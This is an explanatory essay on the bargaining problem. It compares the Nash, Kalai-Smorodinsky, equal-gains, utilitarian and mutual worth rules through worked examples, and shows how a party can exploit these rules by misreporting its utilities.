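# Dividing gains from trade between agents with different values, and how bargaining rules can be exploited

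## What do agents with different values gain from a deal?

In economics and game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two parties can both do better by cooperating than by acting alone, but rank the possible ways of cooperating differently. An employer and a trade union face this problem over wages, as do two governments over a trade treaty. The mathematician John Nash gave the subject its modern form. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he set out to calculate how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each party, using only what each party wants and what each would get without a deal.

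Economists usually apply the theory to people with different tastes or possessions, such as two children who would each rather eat the other's packed lunch. It also applies to people who disagree about what is good. The philosopher Toby Ord calls exchanges made possible by differences in moral outlook "moral trade". *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) opens with the example of Victoria, who is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to the global poor but thinks animals do not matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone, but each makes a small sacrifice and gets something he or she values far more.

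Even direct opponents can find a trade. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity fighting over the same bill. The two gifts roughly cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so both prefer that the whole $2,000 go there. The trade can work even if they disagree considerably about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then values the two opposing gifts at a net $500 or so for their own cause, and still prefers the switch if a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own side's campaigners.

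### Utility functions and lotteries

Bargaining theory compares possible deals using a utility function for each party, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that the party prefers. Numbers that record only the order of preference are not enough for bargaining, because parties often have to weigh risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two coin tosses, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only an order, the best outcome could just as well be numbered 10 instead of 5, and then the second toss would have the higher average.

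The standard way to measure strength of preference, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to use lotteries, meaning options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose this happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4, which is the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

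Nash lists the assumptions about an agent that make this possible. The agent can compare any two prospects, and its preferences do not run in circles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. And it can exchange a prize in a lottery for an equally good prize without caring about the difference. For any agent of this kind there is a utility function u under which the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

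u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

These conditions do not fix the zero or the unit of the scale. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Giving the traveller's cities the values 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 3/4 and 1 would not change any of her choices.

Utilities cannot be compared between people, which is awkward for bargaining. Two travellers may make identical choices among all cities and all lotteries even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad option. Their choices do not reveal this difference, so without some further assumption it makes no sense to say that a deal gives one party more utility than the other.

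### Ada and Ben

A small example brings the remaining concepts together. Ada wants there to be as many gardens as possible, and Ben wants there to be as many ships as possible. Ada's site can make either 1 garden or 3 ships. Ben's can make either 2 gardens or 1 ship. Ada values each garden at 1 and each ship at 0, and Ben values each ship at 1 and each garden at 0. Neither minds who builds a thing or who owns it. They can use the two sites in four ways:

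| Plan | Ada's site makes | Ben's site makes | Utilities (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 1 garden | 1 ship | (1, 1) |
| Swapping sites | 3 ships | 2 gardens | (2, 3) |
| All gardens | 1 garden | 2 gardens | (3, 0) |
| All ships | 3 ships | 1 ship | (0, 4) |

Swapping sites gives Ada two gardens instead of one and Ben three ships instead of one. Neither has come to care about what the other wants. Ada places no value on ships, but she lets her site produce three of them in return for the use of Ben's site, which is better than hers at making gardens. Stuart Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) describes such a deal as an exchange of access to each other's decisions. Here, Ada decides what Ben's site will make, and Ben decides what Ada's will make.

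The gain from a deal depends on a mismatch between what each party owns and what it wants. If Ada's site could have made 3 gardens or 1 ship, and Ben's 1 garden or 2 ships, then acting alone, Ada would have made 3 gardens and Ben 2 ships, and no deal could have made both better off.

The utilities in the table also reflect the agents' attitudes to risk. Ada values every garden equally, so she is indifferent between getting two gardens for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of three gardens and a 1/3 chance of none. A more cautious Ada would want better odds before taking the lottery, so she would have a different utility function, even though she too would always prefer more gardens to fewer.

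Ada and Ben can also agree on a lottery between plans. In the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, the economist Özgür Kıbrıs (2008) gives the example of a couple who cannot decide between the park and the cinema, and agree to toss a coin or let the weather decide. Each of them values the coin toss at the average of their values for the two outings. If Ada and Ben toss a coin between swapping sites and making only ships, the toss is worth (1, 3.5).

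The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that the parties can reach together, including through lotteries. On a graph with Ada's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, it is a four-sided figure with the four plans at its corners. (Leaving a site idle would add some worse points below and to the left.) The parties can always mix two plans by lottery, so the set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

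The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where neither party can gain without the other losing. For Ada and Ben it consists of two straight lines. The first runs from (3, 0), where everything is gardens, to the swap at (2, 3), and along it Ben gains three units for every unit Ada gives up. The second runs from (2, 3) to (0, 4), and along it Ada gives up two units for every unit Ben gains. A coin toss between all gardens and all ships is worth only (1.5, 2), which is below the frontier because both parties do better by swapping.

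If Ada and Ben make no deal, they get the utilities (1, 1). This is called the disagreement point, though some authors call it the default point or the threat point. Kıbrıs stresses that it differs from every other point in the feasible set because either party can bring it about alone, by refusing to agree, while a deal requires the consent of both. A rational party will reject any deal that leaves it worse off than the disagreement point, so Ada will not accept all ships and Ben will not accept all gardens, which are the two ends of the frontier. They can still negotiate over the stretch from (1, 3.5), where Ben takes the whole benefit, through the swap at (2, 3), to (8/3, 1), where Ada takes the whole benefit. They can reach that last point by a lottery with a 1/3 chance of the swap and a 2/3 chance of all gardens.

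A party's gain from trade is its utility from the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point. The swap gives Ada a gain of 1 and Ben a gain of 2. The units are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Ben benefits twice as much. If we counted each of Ada's gardens as 10, her gain would be 10, but her choices would all stay the same.

### What happens if there is no deal

In simple trade, the disagreement point is easy to find. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, which are together worth 12 to him. Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, which are together worth 6 to him. If they do not trade, each keeps what he brought. If Bill trades everything except the box for the pen, the toy and the knife, he ends up with goods worth 24 to him, and Jack ends up with goods worth 11 to him. Armstrong notes that the disagreement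 point is also easy to find in cases like Ada's and Ben's, where each party builds purely for itself by default.

These cases are clear because of an assumption Nash states at the outset, that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Ada and Ben come close enough to meeting it. Ada could build ships without being asked, but she has no reason to, and she can't push Ben below the 1 that he can secure by himself.

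Rebecca and Christopher do not meet this condition. Rebecca's gift to the gun rights charity makes the world worse in Christopher's eyes, and she needs no permission to make it. The value of their deal therefore depends on what each intended to do with the money otherwise, which is much harder to check than the contents of Bill's bag. If Rebecca had planned to give the $1,000 anyway, she is offering to give something up. If she thought of the gift only because Christopher might pay to stop it, she is making a threat. Armstrong thinks the default, or status quo, most clearly separates threats from offers, but he leaves open how to establish it.

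The same uncertainty appears if Ben can ruin whatever Ada plants. The outcome without a deal might then be (1, 1) or (0, 1), and in the second case Ada would have reason to accept deals she would otherwise turn down. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations in which threats play a part. Society can also lose, because parties may spend resources on improving their own fallback or damaging their opponent's instead of on production. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Bargaining*, describe the result as a larger piece of a smaller pie. In the worst case, the contest uses up the entire value of the prize.

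### Dividing the gains and reporting the values

Even if Ada and Ben agree on the disagreement point, they still have to choose one point on the part of the frontier open to them. Wanting to avoid waste doesn't settle the choice, because no point on the frontier is wasteful. Bill and Jack face the same kind of choice. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 if the trade includes Bill's ball, but Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4 if Bill keeps it and the rest of the trade goes ahead. Both trades are on the frontier, and including the ball benefits Jack at Bill's expense.

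A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from the feasible set, given the disagreement point. Some rules maximise the product of the two gains, and others equalise the gains in some sense. Kıbrıs says such a rule can be read either as a prediction of where rational negotiators will end up, which is how Nash meant it, or as the kind of advice an arbitrator might give about a good compromise.

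A separate problem is where the utility figures come from. The rules that Kıbrıs surveys use only the feasible set and the disagreement point, both expressed in utilities. If a quarrel over tariffs and a quarrel over an inheritance produce the same figures, they get the same solution. Critics have objected to this feature, called welfarism, because it discards everything else about the situation. It also gives much influence to whoever supplies the figures. Nash avoided this difficulty by assuming that each party fully knows the other's preferences. Ben can inspect Ada's site and see that it makes 1 garden or 3 ships, but he may have only her word for what a garden is worth to her.

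A misreport is a declared utility function that differs from the true one. If Ada declares 10 per garden instead of 1, she has only changed the unit, which won't affect the result unless the rule compares the two parties' gains directly. A more serious misreport changes the preferences themselves. Suppose Ada declares that one garden is worth 1 to her, two are worth 1.2 and three are worth 3. This falsely implies that she would rather toss a coin between three gardens and none than have two for certain. In declared utilities, the swap has moved from (2, 3) to (1.2, 3), so Ada appears to gain almost nothing from it. The rule picks an outcome using her declared utilities, but how much she benefits from that outcome depends on her true ones.

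Stated exactly, let f(u, v) be the outcome that a rule picks when one party declares u and the other declares v. The rule is exploitable if, for some true utility function u, some misreport u′ and some declaration v by the other party,

u(f(u′, v)) > u(f(u, v)),

or if the same holds with the parties' roles reversed. It is strategy-proof if this never happens, so that honesty is best for each party whatever the other declares.

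A rule is exploitable if a party can profit by lying in at least one situation. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, points out that this definition leaves open how large the profit is, and that a liar generally has to know what the other party wants in order to gain. He also shows that fixing the disagreement point from outside, so that neither party's declarations can change it, does not remove the problem. Ada and Ben could agree that failing to reach a deal means (1, 1) and still have reason to lie about how much they value every other outcome.

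## What rules divide the gains, and what does each one give?

Ada and Ben still have to choose a point on the frontier between (1, 3.5) and (8/3, 1). The table shows what five rules give them if both report their utilities honestly.

| Rule | What it chooses | Utilities (Ada, Ben) | How they carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of gains | (2, 3) | Swap sites |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The same fraction of the largest gain each could hope for | (2.11, 2.67) | 8/9 chance of the swap, 1/9 chance of all gardens |
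| Equal gains | The same gain for both | (2.25, 2.25) | 3/4 chance of the swap, 1/4 chance of all gardens |
| Plain sum | The largest total utility | (2, 3) | Swap sites |
| Mutual worth | The largest total after Armstrong's rescaling | (2, 3) | Swap sites |

Three of the rules give the same outcome, the swap, because it is at a sharp corner of the frontier, and a rule has to favour one party quite strongly to give any other outcome. In other cases these three rules give different outcomes.

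In the formulas below, x and y are Ada's and Ben's utilities from a deal, and dA and dB, both equal to 1, are their utilities at the disagreement point.

### The Nash solution

The Nash solution is the feasible point with the largest product of gains,

(x − dA)(y − dB),

among the points where neither party does worse than with no deal. Between (1, 3.5) and the swap, Ben's utility is 4 − x/2, so the product is (x − 1)(3 − x/2), which grows until x reaches 2. Between the swap and (8/3, 1), Ben's utility is 9 − 3x, so the product is (x − 1)(8 − 3x), which shrinks as x rises above 2. The maximum is at the swap, where the product is 1 × 2 = 2.

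It is not obvious why anyone should care about a product of utilities, and Armstrong complains in *Gains from trade* that it makes no intrinsic sense. But Nash did not start from the product. He derived it from four conditions, or axioms, that he thought any reasonable solution should meet:

- Efficiency: no feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Nash reads this as equal bargaining skill.
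- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility function does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the outcome the rule chose is still available, the rule still chooses it.

Ada and Ben's case illustrates Nash's proof. Scale invariance lets us measure each party's gain in multiples of what the swap gives it. The swap is then at (1, 1), all gardens at (2, −0.5) and all ships at (−1, 1.5). No plan has a total above 2, so no lottery does either. This limit follows from the swap having the largest product, because if some feasible point had a total above 2, mixing a little of it into the swap would raise the product above 1. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where the total is 2. If every point of the square were feasible,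 efficiency and symmetry would leave only (1, 1). The actual feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence the answer is still (1, 1), which is the swap.

Most of the controversy is about independence. Nash defends it by imagining two people who have agreed on which bargain would be fair. They should be willing to promise not to try for certain other bargains, which they were not going to make anyway, and the promise should not change what is fair. But the excluded bargains may all have favoured the same party. William Thomson's survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022) attributes this criticism to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, and notes that Nash himself expressed misgivings in 1953.

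Suppose a new regulation limits Ada and Ben to three ships in total. This rules out the all-ships option, so the most Ben can hope for falls from 3.5 to 3. The Nash solution is still the swap. One could argue that this is sensible, because nobody was going to build four ships, or that Ben has lost leverage and should expect a worse deal.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept the axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with a condition called monotonicity. They showed that these four axioms lead to a different rule.

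Their rule starts from the best that each party could hope for. Let mA be the highest utility that Ada can get without pushing Ben below dB, and let mB be the highest that Ben can get without pushing Ada below dA. The pair (mA, mB) is called the ideal point, and it's normally out of reach. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the highest feasible point at which

(x − dA)/(mA − dA) = (y − dB)/(mB − dB).

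Ada can get at most 8/3, a gain of 5/3, and Ben can get at most 3.5, a gain of 5/2. If each gets the same fraction t of their largest gain, Ada ends up with x = 1 + 5t/3 and Ben with y = 1 + 5t/2. The frontier on Ada's side of the swap is y = 9 − 3x. Substituting gives 1 + 5t/2 = 6 − 5t, so t = 2/3. Each party gets two-thirds of its largest possible gain, and the outcome is (19/9, 8/3), or about (2.11, 2.67).

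Monotonicity requires that better opportunities for a party do not harm it. Suppose the feasible set grows so that, for each level of utility Ada might get, Ben can get at least as much as before, while the most Ada can get stays the same. Then Ben must not end up with less, and the same must hold with the roles reversed.

The Nash solution can violate this. For example, suppose two business partners have three plans, which give them gains of (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), and they can always discard part of a gain. The Nash solution is (7, 7), with a product of 49. They then discover a fourth plan, which gives (10, 6). Whatever gain the first partner insists on, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (10, 6), with a product of 60, so the second partner loses 1 and would have been better off concealing the new plan. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves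 from (7, 7) to about (7.14, 7.14), so both partners benefit.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, however, violates independence. Under the three-ship limit, Ben's largest possible gain falls from 5/2 to 2, and the solution moves from (2.11, 2.67) to about (2.19, 2.43). Ben loses almost a quarter of a ship on average, although the old lottery gave no chance to the plan that the limit ruled out. Exactly one rule satisfies each set of four axioms, so no efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity.

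*Fair Bargains*, by Mariotti, defends the Nash solution without assuming independence. It starts from a principle of justice due to Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. An outcome is unfair if some other feasible outcome would be better for both parties, or would be better for both if they traded places in it. Checking this requires a common unit of utility, which an arbitrator usually doesn't have. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that never violates the principle, whatever the correct unit is.

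The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can violate it for Ada and Ben. Suppose that a ship is worth 0.58 times as much to Ben as a garden is to Ada. The Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery then gives gains of 1.11 to Ada and 0.97 to Ben, while the swap gives 1 to Ada and 1.16 to Ben. With the swap, the larger gain is 1.16 instead of 1.11, and the smaller is 1 instead of 0.97, so an arbitrator who does not care who gets which gain should prefer the swap. This is a good argument for anyone who thinks that utilities are comparable in principle but that nobody can measure the exchange rate, though it has less force for someone who thinks there is no true exchange rate.

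### The equal-gains solution

The equal-gains solution, also known as the egalitarian solution, is the highest feasible point at which

x − dA = y − dB.

Ada and Ben both start from 1, so they must end with the same number. Setting y = x in y = 9 − 3x gives (2.25, 2.25), a gain of 1.25 each.

In 1977 Ehud Kalai characterised a wider family of rules, which keep the parties' gains in a fixed proportion. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, gives an improved version of the theorem that he credits to Alvin Roth. If the parties can always discard utility, the proportional rules are the only ones that satisfy independence, monotonicity and three milder conditions: both parties gain whenever both can, small changes in the feasible set change the outcome only slightly, and multiplying both parties' utilities by the same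 number multiplies the outcome by that number. If symmetry is also required, the parties gain equally.

Equal gains therefore avoids the conflict between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. Ada and Ben get (2.25, 2.25) with or without the three-ship limit, and the two partners move from (7, 7) to (7.14, 7.14) when they discover the new plan. Under this rule, no new option can harm either party. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is monotonic only in a weaker sense. If the government lifts the three-ship limit, Ben benefits, but Ada falls from 2.19 to 2.11. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended equal gains to larger groups, in which smaller coalitions can also cooperate, and found that the resulting rules are the only monotonic ones that satisfy some other weak axioms.

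Equal gains also gives the same result whether the parties negotiate all at once or in stages, a property that Kalai called step-by-step negotiation. Suppose the partners settle on (7, 7), then discover the plan worth (10, 6) and treat (7, 7) as the new disagreement point. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give (7.25, 7.1), which neither would have given if the partners had known all four plans from the start. Equal gains gives (7.14, 7.14) either way, so the partners have no reason to argue about the agenda.

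In exchange for all this, we give up scale invariance. If we count each of Ada's gardens as 10 instead of 1, equal gains leaves her with only 1.24 gardens on average and gives Ben 3.38 ships. A common unit is easier to accept in the setting that *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes, where the parties are dividing a resource and utility means how much money each would pay for a share.

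Equal gains can also be wasteful. If a regulation limited Ada and Ben to two gardens, the rule would give (2, 2), although the swap gives (2, 3). Ben would have to leave a ship unbuilt to keep his gain equal to Ada's. The rule guarantees only that no other outcome is better for both parties.

### The plain sum of utilities

The plain sum, or utilitarian, rule maximises

x + y.

The swap has a total of 5, compared with 4 for all ships, 3 for all gardens and 2 for acting alone. The disagreement point affects the outcome only if the rule excludes deals that leave a party worse off than they would be with no deal, as Rachmilevitch's version does.

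The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Its best defence is that someone who is equally likely to be Ada or Ben, without knowing which, would want the total to be as large as possible, because her expected utility is half of it. Unlike the rules above, this rule is also consistent over time. If a coin toss will decide which of two bargaining problems Ada and Ben face, the plan with the highest expected total is the one that gives the highest total in each problem, so they have no reason to revise it once the coin has landed.

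Bill and Jack's barter shows that maximizing the sum of the gains and maximizing their product can lead to different deals. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack his ball because this raises the product of their gains from 14 × 4 = 56 to 12 × 5 = 60. Weiß and Helmedag (2007), in *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange*, point out that the ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If the units are comparable, handing it over lowers the total gain from 18 to 17. Bill gives it up because he has no better way to compensate Jack.

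If utility is measured in money and side payments are possible, the partners can achieve the total of 18 and divide it however they like. Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal gains then all give 9 to each, while maximizing the plain sum allows any division. Weiß and Helmedag note that Bill might prefer to keep bartering, because he gained 12 in Nash's solution without money.

Like the equal-gains rule, the plain-sum rule depends on the units of utility. If each of Ada's gardens counts as 10, the rule chooses all gardens, which leaves Ben with nothing. If it must also give Ben at least his disagreement utility, it chooses (8/3, 1), and Ada takes the whole gain.

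Rachmilevitch found that the Nash solution, which does not need a common unit, is closely related to two rules that do, equalising the gains and maximising their sum. For any bargaining problem, the units can be chosen so that the Nash solution does both. For two parties, it is also the only scale-invariant and continuous rule that always gives each party at least the smaller of the amounts it would get under those two rules.

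The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has a matching result, with equal sacrifice in place of the plain sum. Under equal sacrifice, each party falls short of the best it could hope for by the same amount, which gives Ada and Ben about (2.04, 2.88). Kalai-Smorodinsky is the only scale-invariant rule that always gives each party at least the smaller of its equal-gains and equal-sacrifice utilities. The Nash solution fails this test here because it gives Ada 2, less than she gets under equal gains (2.25) or equal sacrifice (2.04). The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whether one cares more about the total or about how much each side concedes.

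### The mutual worth solution

Armstrong wanted to add utilities together too, but with units that reflect how much power each party has. His example is a meeting between the New Republic, which spans a galaxy, and a slug that owns at most one leaf. If each party's worst possible outcome were set at 0 and its best at 1, maximising the sum would give the slug's preferences as much weight as the Republic's, and a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production would go towards satisfying the slug. Armstrong argues that the Republic would never accept this. He also doubts that it is fair, because the Republic's preferences combine those of countless individuals.

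He proposes to set the disagreement point at 0 and to set 1 at what he calls the utopia point, where a party controls all of the other's choices as well as its own. If UA and UB are the parties' utilities at their utopia points, the mutual worth solution maximises

(x − dA)/(UA − dA) + (y − dB)/(UB − dB).

The Republic would gain one more leaf by controlling the slug, while the slug would gain a galaxy's worth of leaves by controlling the Republic. The rule rescales both gains to 1. This stretches the Republic's gain, which gives its utility function an enormous weight, and shrinks the slug's, so the slug's preferences count for very little.

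Ada's utopia is all gardens, a gain of 2, and Ben's is all ships, a gain of 3. The swap therefore scores 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, all gardens scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, all ships scores −1/2 + 1 = 1/2, and acting alone scores 0. A lottery can't score more than the best plan in it, so the solution is the swap.

The standard Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses an ideal point, which is each party's highest utility among outcomes that leave the other with at least its disagreement utility. Armstrong says that it uses the utopia points, which don't have this restriction. For Ada and Ben, the ideal point is (8/3, 3.5), whereas their utopia utilities are 3 and 4. Thomson lists the unrestricted version as a separate rule, the Kalai-Rosenthal solution. Both versions give the same result for Ada and Ben because their maximum gains over disagreement are in the same ratio, 5/3 to 5/2 in one and 2 to 3 in the other. The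 results can differ a lot when one party's favorite outcome is ruinous for the other.

The slug is a problem for rules that ignore the disagreement point, but neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would make the Republic give up more than it gains from the slug. Armstrong argues against Kalai-Smorodinsky on the grounds that mutual worth does better in expectation when a party doesn't know whom it will meet. On his scale, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same score, which is 5/9 for Ada and Ben, while mutual worth gives Ada 1/2 and Ben 2/3. A party equally likely to be in either position can expect 7/12 under mutual worth, slightly more than 5/9. Mutual worth maximises the total score, so the average can never be lower than under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

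This argument averages a party's scores across different meetings as if a score of 1 were always worth the same to that party, but for the Republic that score means one leaf in a meeting with the slug and perhaps a second galaxy in a meeting with an equal. Parties also usually know something about their own position. A commenter on *Gains from trade* imagined that Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing. If all three value resources linearly, Alice will either lose everything to Carol or gain Dave's tiny holdings. Armstrong answered that he had assumed maximum ignorance about future partners, and agreed that Alice would prefer the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if she knew this much.

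As the example suggests, mutual worth can leave a party worse off than if it had refused to deal. If the highest available total comes from scores of 1/2 and −1/4, the rule chooses that outcome, even though the second party loses. Armstrong thinks such cases will be rare, and that parties should accept the risk because they are as likely to gain from such a deal as to lose. No score can exceed 1 and the total cannot be negative, so nobody can lose more than they could have hoped to gain. The Republic, for instance, risks at most the equivalent of a leaf. Armstrong considers a version restricted to deals that benefit both parties, but he expects it to do worse on average.

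Wei Dai, another commenter, showed how large the loss can be. Alice and Bob each own one unit of a divisible resource. Alice's utility equals the amount she has. Bob's does too, up to one unit. Beyond that it rises only a ninth as fast, until it stops at 1.1 when he has 1.9 units. Control over Bob would raise Alice's utility by 1, while control over Alice would raise Bob's by only 0.1, so the rule multiplies Bob's utility by 10. Each unit beyond his first then adds 10/9 to Bob's scaled utility until he has 1.9, while each unit adds only 1 to Alice's. The rule therefore gives Bob 1.9 of the 2 units and leaves Alice with 0.1.

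Armstrong accepted the calculation but thinks the problem is Bob's low utopia point, not diminishing returns as such. He also thinks a steep rise in utility in the right place can help the other side just as well. If Alice's utility jumped to 2 once she had 1.05 units, she would get 1.05 and Bob 0.95. This is true, but the difficulty remains. Wei Dai's example has no gains from trade to divide, because any transfer that helps one party hurts the other. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would leave Alice and Bob with one unit each. Under mutual worth, Alice loses 90 percent of her property because of the shape of Bob's utility function, which she may know only from what Bob declares.

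## How can one party profit by lying about what it wants?

Suppose Ben knows exactly what Ada wants, Ada declares her true utilities, and both will accept the outcome a bargaining solution selects from the utilities they declare. Ada could lie too, but it's easier to see what a lie can achieve when only one party lies.

### A lie that pays and a lie that backfires

If both parties are honest, the Nash solution selects the swap, worth (2, 3). Ben would prefer an outcome closer to (1, 3.5), where he gets the whole benefit, so he declares false values for two of the four plans.

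| Plan | Ada's utility | Ben's true utility | Ben's declared utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapping sites | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All gardens | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| All ships | 0 | 4 | 4 |

According to the declarations, the swap is worse for Ben than no deal, and the only efficient deals that benefit both parties are lotteries between the swap and all ships. If such a lottery gives Ada x gardens on average, Ben's declared utility is 4 − 2x. The Nash solution therefore maximises (x − 1)(3 − 2x), which is largest at x = 1.25, or a 62.5 percent chance of the swap and a 37.5 percent chance of all ships. Ben's true utility is 0.625 × 3 + 0.375 × 4 = 3.375, so the true utilities are (1.25, 3.375). Ben has gained three-eighths of a ship by lying, and Ada has lost three-quarters of a garden.

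Ada may not notice anything wrong. According to the declarations, she could have gained at most 0.5 and Ben at most 1, and each gets exactly half of their own maximum.

The false numbers are also coherent. They match the preferences of someone who dislikes gardens so much that each one cancels out the benefit of 4.5 ships. For such a person, acting alone would be worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, the swap −6, all gardens −13.5 and all ships 4. Shifting and rescaling these values gives the numbers in the table. Ben does not actually mind gardens at all, but he pretends that every garden Ada gets is a sacrifice for which he needs compensation in ships. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes a similar lie under the egalitarian rule as a familiar bargaining tactic, in which a party plays down the value of its own share and exaggerates the value of the other's.

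Ben can go further. If he claims that each garden cancels out c ships, where c is at least 3/4, Ada's gain from the deal is

2.5/(1 + 2c).

This is 0.25 when c is 4.5, and about 0.025 when c is 50. As c grows, Ben's declared value for the swap falls towards −2 and his declared value for all gardens falls towards −5. Ada's gain shrinks towards zero, and Ben's true utility approaches 3.5. But if he declares values of −2 or less for the swap and −5 or less for all gardens, no lottery appears to benefit both parties. They then act alone, and Ben gets 1 instead of the 3 he could have had by being honest.

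Ben also has to lie about the right outcomes. Suppose he declares the swap to be worth 0 but reports everything else truthfully. Under the declared values, a lottery between all gardens and all ships is now better than the swap. For example, a 2/3 chance of all gardens and a 1/3 chance of all ships gives Ada the same two gardens on average, while Ben's declared utility rises from 0 to 4/3. The Nash solution chooses all gardens with a probability of about 54 percent and all ships otherwise, which is truly worth 1.625 to Ada and 1.83 to Ben. Both do worse than if Ben had been honest, and Ben loses more than a ship. The profitable lie therefore also lowers the declared value of all gardens, even though nobody was going to choose that outcome.

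The profitable lie in the table works against the other rules as well, assuming that they accept Ben's figures as they stand.

| Rule | True utilities if Ben is honest | True utilities if Ben lies |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (2, 3) | (1.25, 3.38) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (2.11, 2.67) | (1.25, 3.38) |
| Equal gains | (2.25, 2.25) | (1.33, 3.33) |
| Plain sum | (2, 3) | (0, 4) |
| Mutual worth | (2, 3) | (0, 4) |

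Ada does worst under the plain sum and mutual worth rules. Neither guarantees her what she would get without a deal, so Ben can get all ships for certain, and Ada loses the garden she could have built by herself.

### Why no efficient and symmetric rule is safe

Armstrong has a short proof that every efficient and symmetric rule that depends only on utilities can be exploited by lying. The proof does not assume scale invariance or any of the other axioms that distinguish the Nash solution from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

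The proof uses two bargaining problems between players X and Y, each with five possible outcomes. The problems look identical when Y lies about one outcome in Problem A and X lies about two in Problem B.

| Declared utilities (X, Y) in both problems | True utilities in Problem A | True utilities in Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.95, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
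| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

If everyone is honest, both problems are symmetric, so the rule must choose (0.95, 0.95) in Problem A and (0.55, 0.55) in Problem B. These are the only points on their frontiers that give both players the same payoff.

The declared frontier, however, runs in a straight line from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4), and then in another to (1, 0). The rule has to select a point on this frontier, and it has to be the same point in both problems because the rule's inputs are the same.

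Suppose the point lies between (0, 1) and the corner at (0.95, 0.4). It is then a lottery between those two outcomes. Y's true values for them, as given in Problem A, are 1 and 0.95, so the lottery is worth more to Y than the 0.95 it would have got by being honest.

Now suppose the point is at the corner or beyond it. In Problem B, the corner is really worth 0.6 to X and the end of the line is worth 1, so X gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. Wherever the rule puts its point, one of the two lies benefits the player who tells it. Fixing the disagreement point, say at zero for both players, doesn't prevent this, because neither lie involves it.

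A rule that equalises utilities shows how this works in practice. It picks the point where both declared utilities are 19/31, which is a lottery with an 11/31 chance of (0, 1) and a 20/31 chance of the outcome Y has undervalued. In Problem A, Y really gets

11/31 + (20/31 × 0.95) = 30/31,

or about 0.968. X gets only 0.613 instead of 0.95. Y's profit is less than 0.02, and it costs X nineteen times as much.

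The proof shows only that some profitable lie exists, and the profit may be as small as this one. The proof also assumes that the rule uses only the parties' utilities. An arbitrator who could tell Problem A from Problem B by some other feature, such as what the parties were dividing, would not have to choose the same point in both.

### How much the liar can take

Armstrong concluded in 2013 that a liar who knows everyone's preferences can make the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or mutual worth solution choose any single plan that the rule allows. For Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, this means any plan that both parties prefer to no deal. The liar claims to prefer no deal to every other such plan, which leaves the rule with only one option.

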